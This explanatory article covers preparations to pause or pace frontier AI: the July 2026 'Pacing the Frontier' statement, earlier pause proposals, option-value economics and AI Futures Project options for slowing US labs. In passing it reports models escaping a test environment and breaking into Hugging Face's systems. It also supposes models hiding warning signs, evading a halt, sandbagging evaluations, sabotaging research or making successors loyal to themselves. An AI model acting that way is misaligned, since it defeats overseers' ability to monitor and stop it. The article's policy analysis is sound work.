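# Preparing the means to pause frontier AI development without committing to a pause

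## What does it mean to prepare a pause without calling one?

Pause readiness means preparing the laws, technology and institutions that would let governments and companies halt or slow frontier AI development if they decided to. Frontier AI development is work on the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A halt is a temporary or open-ended stop to specified AI activities, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. Researchers had been discussing such preparations for some years when, in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The short statement asked the US government to help build the means of slowing the signatories' own work. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction some press coverage missed.

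### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after every error. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Inference means running the trained model, whether to answer a question or to work through a long task as an agent. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific assessment, reports that developers increasingly make progress through refinements after pre-training, so a rule that stopped only the big initial runs would let much of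 the work continue.

Frontier AI development depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations done on them. Compute matters to anyone planning a halt because it is the most physical part of AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that advanced training needs many chips, that large numbers of chips are detectable, that inspectors can count them, and that only a concentrated supply chain produces them. They also warn that this may not last, because better algorithms could cut the number of chips a dangerous model needs and more countries could learn to make their own.

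AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Some of it has already happened. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they say this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. On a standing test of speeding up the training code for a small model, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude was still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on.

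If AI systems learned to do that too, they could design and build their own successors with little or no human input, which is called recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark write that it has not arrived and is not inevitable, but that it would make the pace of progress depend on the supply of compute and the efficiency of algorithms rather than on human researchers. "Takeoff" means the climb from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff would take weeks or months. It may be slower than that, because speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck somewhere else. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. But nobody knows how much these bottlenecks would slow things down, and a government that waited to find out might have very little time left to build the means to pause.

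### Four things that are easy to confuse

To call a pause is to ask developers to stop now. That makes sense only for someone who thinks the danger already justifies the cost of stopping. To prepare a pause is to build the ability and leave the decision for later, and its supporters need to believe a good deal less: that somebody may one day have good reason to want a halt, and that nobody could improvise one in time. (Whether the ability is worth its price is a further matter, and partly one of economics.)

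Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it, for example by requiring longer testing between one model and the next. As with a halt, one can pace now or prepare to pace later.

A kill switch, in the ordinary sense, turns off a single deployed system, such as an agent that has started breaking into other people's computers. An operator could use one and still start training a more capable successor the same day.

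People often confuse preparing for a pause with calling for one. ABC11 ran a CNN wire story about the July statement under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), though the statement requested the means to slow down, not a slowdown itself. Congressman Ted Lieu tied the same statement to a proposed kill-switch bill, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" for the infrastructure that would let some legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development worldwide, for decades if need be. Shutting down one rogue system in an emergency is a small part of what they mean by the term.

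### From the 2023 letter to the essays of June 2026

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* clarified that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

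More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and no laboratory paused. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own look back a year later, found that the companies had if anything sped up. Aguirre blames commercial pressure, but the letter also had a practical gap, since its signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" when no one had a way to verify it. They did ask for regulators, auditors, and the tracking of large pools of compute, but as work for developers and policymakers to take up alongside the pause. Most later proposals put this work before any pause.

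*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tied a halt to a test result where the open letter had tied it to the calendar. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development activities and notifies the others, who stop related work as well. They then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in four versions of increasing strictness:

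- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions;
- a single auditor tests everyone's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails;
- the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The paper calls the scheme promising but notes that competitors who agree to jointly stop work may be breaking antitrust law. Companies that wanted to coordinate might therefore need someone to resolve this legal problem beforehand.

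By May 2025 MIRI was asking for the preparation itself. Barnett and Scher think that near-term superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, and they would like a worldwide halt, perhaps lasting decades, but they concede that the political will for one does not exist. They therefore mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They argue that someone can support this without wanting an immediate shutdown or sharing their view of the risks, because the ability to monitor and restrict frontier AI would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The argument for building the infrastructure early is mostly about time, since it could take years to build, according to MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda.

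MIRI would start with the off switch if a halt is not yet feasible, and it fully expects that someone will need to use it. This position does not make the argument for readiness wrong, but it does explain why some people take "prepare to pause" to mean pausing in stages. Other campaigners never distinguished preparing for a pause from calling for one. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly backed it.

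Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism when it published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In it, Favaro and Clark argue that the world would be better off if it were able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that institutions and alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) can keep up. They do not recommend a pause now. They say that one laboratory could stop on its own tomorrow, but that this would mainly change which laboratory is ahead.

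A pause that did more would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Favaro and Clark are fairly pessimistic about checking, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the hardware has many innocent uses, and whoever cheats may take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can verify such agreements, but note that similar regimes took decades to build. Anthropic promised research towards the missing systems and said it would expect to slow down too if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

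OpenAI followed four days later, more briefly. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organisation should coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when needed. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore planning to speed up the process it wanted the world to be able to slow. These positions are just about consistent if one thinks, as Altman and Pachocki do, that alignment research needs AI help, but the two men leave it to others to build the means of slowing down.

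### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

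The signatories start from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They warn that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because it would risk losing to those who carry on, even if all of them would be safer slowing down together. Since the tools for slowing down together do not exist, the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

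The signatories ask for nothing more than this. They name no date or danger threshold for a pause, do not describe the tools, and commit their employers to nothing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter worked because of this restraint, since people could sign if they supported preparing to act, whether or not they thought the time had come.

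The number of signatures rose for several days, so reports give different totals. A copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

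These are very senior people, but relatively few of the labs' other employees signed. Of the 1,134 names on the first day, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. With shares this low, the statement shouldn't be read as the view of the workforce, but they don't show that the rest disagreed. Many of those employees presumably do not work on frontier models, and some may never have seen the statement.

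Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported. Meta was visibly split, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

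The signatories disagree about whether anyone should slow down. Seventy had left public comments by the end of the first day, which are preserved in akrolsmir's copy. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at the same company, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but he thinks AI R&D automation could make it so within a couple of years. Dawn Song of Meta calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and says it may never be necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google expects that an attempt to slow down could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

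Others have doubts about the tools. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many pause proposals would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI isn't sure that AI R&D automation is the right target. The meaning of slowing down is also unsettled. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes it to mean moving effort into safety research without slowing research and development overall, while Lauren Deason of Meta asks for much more clarity about what pacing would be.

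The 70 volunteers among the 1,134 signatories can show how widely views range, but not how many signatories hold each view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to do not want a pause. That is one person's impression, though it fits the statement's cautious wording. Other critics find the statement too cautious. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, complained that it plays down a level of danger that would get a bridge closed at once if engineers suspected it. The signatures do show that people who disagree about much else, including the size of the risk, were willing to ask for the means to slow down.

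Barnett and Scher divide those means into legal, technical and institutional ones. The legal work is to give someone the authority to order a halt, to let competing companies stop together without breaking antitrust law, and to draft the agreements under which other countries would stop too. On the technical side, governments need to know where the chips are and be able to tell what people are using them for, and developers need to guard model weights well enough that a thief cannot carry on the work elsewhere. The institutional work is to have people in place to watch for the evidence that would trigger a halt, decide on it, check that everyone complies, and judge when work can resume. None of the three is much use alone, since a president with full legal powers who didn't know where the chips were could halt only the companies that chose to obey. Barnett and Scher list as an open question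 whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do it.

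## Why would an option to pause be worth paying for?

Chip registries, inspectors and legal staff cost money whether or not anyone orders a halt. Supporters of pause readiness argue that the money buys option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists worked out a theory of option value in the 1970s, largely with forests and other natural environments in mind. The theory gives fairly precise conditions under which keeping a choice open is worth the expense.

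### Irreversible choices when knowledge will improve

Suppose that planners want to build a ring road around Paris through public forest, but don't know how much people will come to value the forest. They might build if the road is worth more than the forest's expected value. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict activities with irreversible effects somewhat.

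Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument with two periods. In period one, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of land. If she develops it, it stays developed in period two. If she leaves it alone, she learns at the start of period two what each use would be worth and picks the better one. A planner who ignores what she will learn values the undeveloped land in period two at the expected worth of whichever use looks better today, max(E[develop], E[preserve]). Its actual expected value is E[max(develop, preserve)], because she can choose after learning what each use is worth, and this is never smaller. The difference is the option value.

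The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Keeping a forest yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later yields 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230.

Investment economists reached much the same idea from the side of the firm. Most investment is hard to undo but easy to delay, as Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out. In their 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck compared the chance to build a factory with a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds uses up its option, so it should count the lost option as part of the factory's cost. This approach is known as real options. Fisher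 showed that the environmental and financial versions are formally equivalent (the OECD chapter cites later work that finds them distinct but related). Both need three conditions:

- some outcome is irreversible, or very expensive to reverse;
- useful information arrives before that outcome does;
- someone is able to act on the information.

An option to pause has value only if continuing development could have irreversible consequences, useful information would arrive in time, and it would be possible to act on that information. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first condition, since humans who lost control to AI systems might never get it back, and nobody can recall model weights after publication. Whether useful information would arrive in time is much more disputed. Pause readiness is meant to provide the ability to act.

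A halt can also do irreversible harm. People may die of diseases that a delayed model would have helped to cure, and a country that stops may not regain its lead. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that could not be recovered but lets irreversible warming continue. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can also gradually reduce the benefits of acting, or remove the chance to act altogether.

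Preparing a pause also differs from preserving a forest. Fisher's planner keeps her option by not developing the land, whereas with pause readiness, AI developers carry on and society pays for the ability to stop them later. In Fisher's model, going ahead in period one commits the planner to development in period two. Readiness would weaken that commitment and therefore makes going ahead more attractive, which can be good or bad.

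### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead with frontier development yields 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.2. The expected value is 80 − 200 = −120. Stopping yields 0, so decision-makers who could choose freely would stop.

A prepared halt that works 40% of the time when it is needed would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.12. If a world that halts in time ends up with 0, the expected value of going ahead rises to 80 − 120 = −40, which is much better but still worse than stopping at the outset. Going ahead breaks even only if the halt works 60% of the time.

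The value of the option to halt depends on what the world would have done without it. If developers would have gone ahead anyway, the option raises the expected value from −120 to −40, a gain of 80. If the world would have stopped but goes ahead because the option is reassuring, the expected value falls from 0 to −40, a loss of 40. On these numbers, the option does more good than harm unless the world is at least twice as likely to go ahead because of it as to go ahead regardless. The option seems to pass that test easily today, because developers are already going ahead. The test would be harder to pass if governments were seriously considering a moratorium, and whether the option breeds complacency is an empirical question.

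The answer also depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is:

| Probability of catastrophe | Going ahead with no halt | Going ahead with a 40% reliable halt | Value of the halt | Reliability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 86 | 8 | none |
| 20% | −120 | −40 | 80 | 60% |
| 90% | −890 | −530 | 360 | about 99% |

Real estimates vary almost as widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%. It also cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and an illustrative figure of 75% for a takeoff at full speed.

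Someone in the bottom row should value the halt highly but still not want to rely on it, which is roughly MIRI's position. In the top row, the halt is worth so little that its side effects could outweigh its value. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which Bulte and colleagues found that option value mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary valuations right. Similarly, a better estimate of the danger might be worth more than a slightly better halt.

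### What the halt's reliability is made of

A halt works only if someone sees the danger in time, someone invokes the halt, and the halt stops the dangerous work. Its reliability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each probability is 80%, the halt works only 51% of the time. Each has to be about 84% for the halt to reach the break-even reliability of 60%.

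Improving the weakest factor therefore helps most. Suppose governments see the danger in 80% of cases, invoke the halt in half of those, and succeed in 95% of their attempts. The halt then works in 38% of all cases. Perfect enforcement would raise this only to 40%, while invoking the halt in 80% of the cases governments see would raise it to 61%. Much of the work on readiness concerns chips and inspections, which have limited value if nobody would give the order.

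One also has to estimate these probabilities specifically for the dangerous cases. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe may be unusually good at hiding the warning signs, and perhaps at getting around the halt, so a drill with a well-behaved model could produce estimates that are far too high.

Upkeep, false alarms and misuse reduce this total. Suppose a halt is wrongly triggered in one in ten of the cases where development would have gone well, and each false alarm forfeits all the benefits. In the 20% case, this subtracts 8 from the original 80, leaving 72. In the 2% case, it subtracts 9.8, which is more than the halt is worth. Most false alarms would only delay the benefits, though, and if a delay loses a tenth of them, the 9.8 falls to about 1. A halt that is easy to lift is therefore worth more than one that tends to become permanent.

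The risk that a government would misuse the power to pause is harder to quantify. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, argues that a government would find it difficult to punish one company it dislikes with a compute limit that applies to every company. Singling out a company would be much easier if the rule depended on assessors' judgments of how risky each company was.

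The possibility of a halt may also deter investors, even if no halt ever happens. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law, although implants are a rather distant comparison for AI.

### Does waiting teach anyone anything?

The example assumes that a world that halts in time is safe. But development eventually resumes after a pause, so the pause helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Gan models this with a laboratory that divides its growing compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The danger at any moment comes partly from operating the current model and partly from advancing to a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both.

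Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario, in which an 18-month takeoff carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the results are implications of those judgments, not forecasts. If a laboratory learns nothing from safety research, holding capability research to a small share of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating each dangerous model. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory could spend a year on safety research alone, then follow its original development path a year late while still using its spare compute for safety research. The chance of catastrophe would then be at most 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

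The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. Even if safety research is useless, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed, and Gan notes that a rapid catch-up could be more dangerous than that.

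Other economists have asked how quickly society should adopt AI when it may turn out to be harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may bring disaster. If disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. Before the disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology only if the immediate gain exceeds an expected loss, which is the product of four things:

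- the current belief that a disaster will ever happen;
- the rate at which it would arrive;
- the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back;
- the cost of being stuck.

As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that a technology is safe, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology with faster growth should often spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows faster too.

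Their model is about adoption rather than frontier development, but it bears on readiness to pause. The expected loss is proportional to the chance of being unable to switch back, so a prepared halt that halved that chance would also halve the expected loss, and faster adoption would become optimal. An accelerationist could therefore consistently support readiness. But if people wrongly believed the halt was reliable, they would go too fast.

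Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption is then generally better, because it reveals harms sooner. This is a serious objection to waiting, and it has some force for frontier AI, since recent evidence of models breaking out of their test environments came from running those models. It is a weaker objection to preparing to pause, which lets people keep learning through use and stop if they dislike what they find. Learning through use also works poorly when a disaster has no smaller version that people could learn from first.

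*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning in both ways. It shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on how fast a technology may scale up, adjusted as knowledge improves. Among policies with that guarantee, only this one would be kept by a regulator that had not bound itself in advance. This favours preparing to pace AI development over preparing only for a complete stop.

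Charles Jones's model of AI and growth, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, does not include learning. In the model, AI raises growth but has a small chance of causing extinction, and whether to use it depends on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. The model can therefore help set the size of the loss in the example (−1,000), but not the value of waiting to find out more.

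### Can people who disagree about the danger agree on readiness?

Barnett and Scher argue that people can support an off switch without sharing their view of the risks, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building one is essential, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Simple arithmetic partly supports them. Ignoring costs, a halt that sometimes works has positive value for anyone who thinks catastrophe is possible. People with very different estimates of the risk can therefore agree to build an off switch if the cost is low enough for the least worried among them, though they would still disagree about when to use it.

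A halt would probably help most against gradual misalignment, where AI systems behave worse over months and leave evidence. Sudden misalignment would be much harder to stop this way. MIRI warns that a catastrophe might come without any earlier disaster as a warning. In that case, a halt triggered by visible harm would come too late, and one triggered by capability thresholds might too.

A halt could limit misuse by preventing the development of more dangerous models, but it could do nothing about model weights already in circulation. The Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, notes that current models can design functional viral genomes. The monitoring and security that a halt requires would probably do more against misuse than the halt itself.

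Rivalry between states limits what one country can gain by stopping alone. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. Barnett and Scher rate an off switch followed by a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and as medium-risk for locking in a bad political order. None of the three alternatives they consider rates better on any of these risks. But these ratings are their own judgments and assume the off switch is used, so they don't establish how much an unused one is worth.

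If progress is slow, a pause may not be needed, and there will be plenty of time to improvise one if it is. Early preparation is then mostly wasted, apart from its side benefits.

So readiness has some value in most of these cases, but different parts of it matter in each. Information about what companies are doing, protection of model weights, and verification are useful in nearly all of them. The power to order a stop is useful in fewer. The Institute for Progress reaches a similar place from a more sceptical starting point, since it is not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. It proposes that any measure governments take now should meet five criteria:

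1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

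The institute identifies 23 measures that it thinks pass. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which would be useful for understanding AI in almost any scenario. Another is to write guidelines in advance on what levels of risk should lead companies to move people and compute from automated AI R&D to safety research or ordinary products.

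These criteria are a sensible way to choose policies under uncertainty, but they favour cheap and inoffensive preparations. A standing authority that could stop any laboratory would be hard to reconcile with the fifth criterion, but without that authority a government might see the danger clearly and still be unable to act. A package that meets all five criteria might therefore not make a halt very reliable.

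### Prepared or improvised?

The worked example compares a prepared halt with no halt, but governments could try to improvise one. If an improvised halt would work 25% of the time and a prepared one 40%, preparation is worth 30 rather than 80.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US could make its own companies pace development today with "essentially no further preparation". The government could order companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the order. The Institute for Progress also thinks the threat of legal action may be enough within the US. If they are right, and if the government has the legal authority, a good part of the domestic option already exists and needs no new spending.

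An improvised halt would be cruder than a prepared one. Companies could stockpile training data, and their staff would go on finding ways to run models more efficiently. The order would also stop safety experiments that need a lot of compute, because inspectors would have no agreed way to tell them from capability research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to run trials now, in which companies spend 5 to 20% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. The Institute for Progress worries more that politicians under pressure after a frightening incident might choose a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the extra compute for anything else.

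Preparation makes the biggest difference internationally. According to the AI Futures Project, countries that had prepared nothing and did not trust each other might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily in order to pause. With the right equipment installed, they could keep the chips running for customers and check that nobody was using them for training. A pause that turned out to be unnecessary would then be much less disruptive, and leaders would presumably be more willing to order one if it did not switch off services their voters use.

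The equipment for verifying a pause is not ready. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe verification as a field in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic measures. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A government short of time could order its own companies to stop within days, but it could not produce tested hardware or a treaty nearly so quickly, so the case for paying early is strongest for hardware and treaties.

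## What activities would stop or slow?

Whoever orders a pause has to say what should stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi, reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, as he said their companies had promised. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deploying new models, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI said it would halt further development at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. These promises cover different activities, since a company could delay a release while training a stronger model, or stop training while still selling its existing models.

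### From banning large training runs to withdrawing one model

The bluntest common proposal is a ban on large training runs. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps chips perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years for 10²⁴. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but the draft limits computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training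 it.

A ban on large pre-training runs alone would miss the training that follows. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, attributes recent leaps in mathematics and hacking mostly to that later training. An order to stop reinforcement learning would target that stage and could leave pre-training alone. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both. It would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, below its cap on pre-training, and the post-training cap would also apply to any further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect. Neither cap would stop developers from getting more out of a finished model with better prompts, which leave its weights unchanged.

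A government could instead let training continue and limit the use of AI in AI research. At the extreme, people would have to write all the code and run all the experiments themselves. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, while customers could still use the same models for everything else. This limit is harder to enforce than a cap on training because someone has to inspect the work itself. A model runs on the same chips whether it is fixing a bank's software or code for training AI.

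A narrower order would restrict a developer's internal use of unreleased models. The developer could train and test a new model but could not yet use it for its own work, where the model might have access to code and computing clusters. Another concern about internal use, according to the Institute for Progress, is that a company whose private models become far more capable than its public ones could gain great economic power, or a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion.

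The narrowest order withdraws one model from service. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, slowing down would probably help, but the company should above all stop using that model until it has a good remedy. Withdrawal lets all other development continue, and it does not work on a model whose weights are public. MIRI's drafters accept that people will keep using such models and try only to prevent large modifications to them.

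### Four options for slowing American developers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to control the pace of AI development at US companies. Its staff had worked on the proposals for about a week and called them tentative. They suggested starting with the simplest and moving towards those that work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary stop on improving frontier models, including internal ones. All compute would go to outside customers, and any chips they did not need would sit idle. The rule is relatively easy to enforce because it has no exceptions to argue about, although it leaves loopholes for stockpiling training data and finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Frontier training would otherwise stop, so no new models are projected while the order lasts. The project regards this as a stopgap until a government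 can set rules for resuming training.

Under the next option, companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, for example 70%, and another for safety research, for example 25%, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its chips. A company could get around the customer share by having a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and send the data back. It could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

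The safety share has a different weakness. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code, so a company that did capabilities research under this heading would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But having to publish would also make companies reluctant to use their best algorithms in safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant to frontier models. The project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it once the rules seem to work. Companies could also meet their safety share by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

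To estimate the effect, the project assumes that the minimums start when AI reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would, so a company would progress as if it were spending 10% of its compute on capabilities. The model projects slower progress, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the dangers are greater and the AI systems can contribute more to alignment research.

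These projections depend on the forecasters' own median guesses about how AI will develop, but the model behind them has become more realistic about compute. According to a later update from the AI Futures Project, the model now simulates the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm helps only after someone has trained an AI with it. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets the model estimate the effects of a policy that takes compute away from development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that progress depends strongly on compute. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in its model, that length grows half as fast if compute grows half as fast.

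Since nobody knows the right shares in advance, the government would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares under the project's proposal. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. According to the project, auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

The third option limits which models may work on AI research, without restricting compute. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project forecasts faster progress under this rule than under the compute minimums at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones, presumably because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when progress is slow but far behind when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI research will ever accelerate much could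 therefore accept the rule easily, because it will hardly matter if they are right. The public would also usually get a model before it began helping to build its successors, and a model able to sabotage AI research would have to wait at least nine months for the chance to do so.

Auditors would have to inspect what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exemptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but a company could try to pass off other work as exempt. It would also be hard to say when the nine months begin. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that the end of training is hard to define, since developers keep adjusting their models. Companies would have a reason to call large updates small if small ones did not restart the nine months, but they might hesitate to fix a dangerous fault if every update did. The same commenter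 worried that capabilities would build up for months without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

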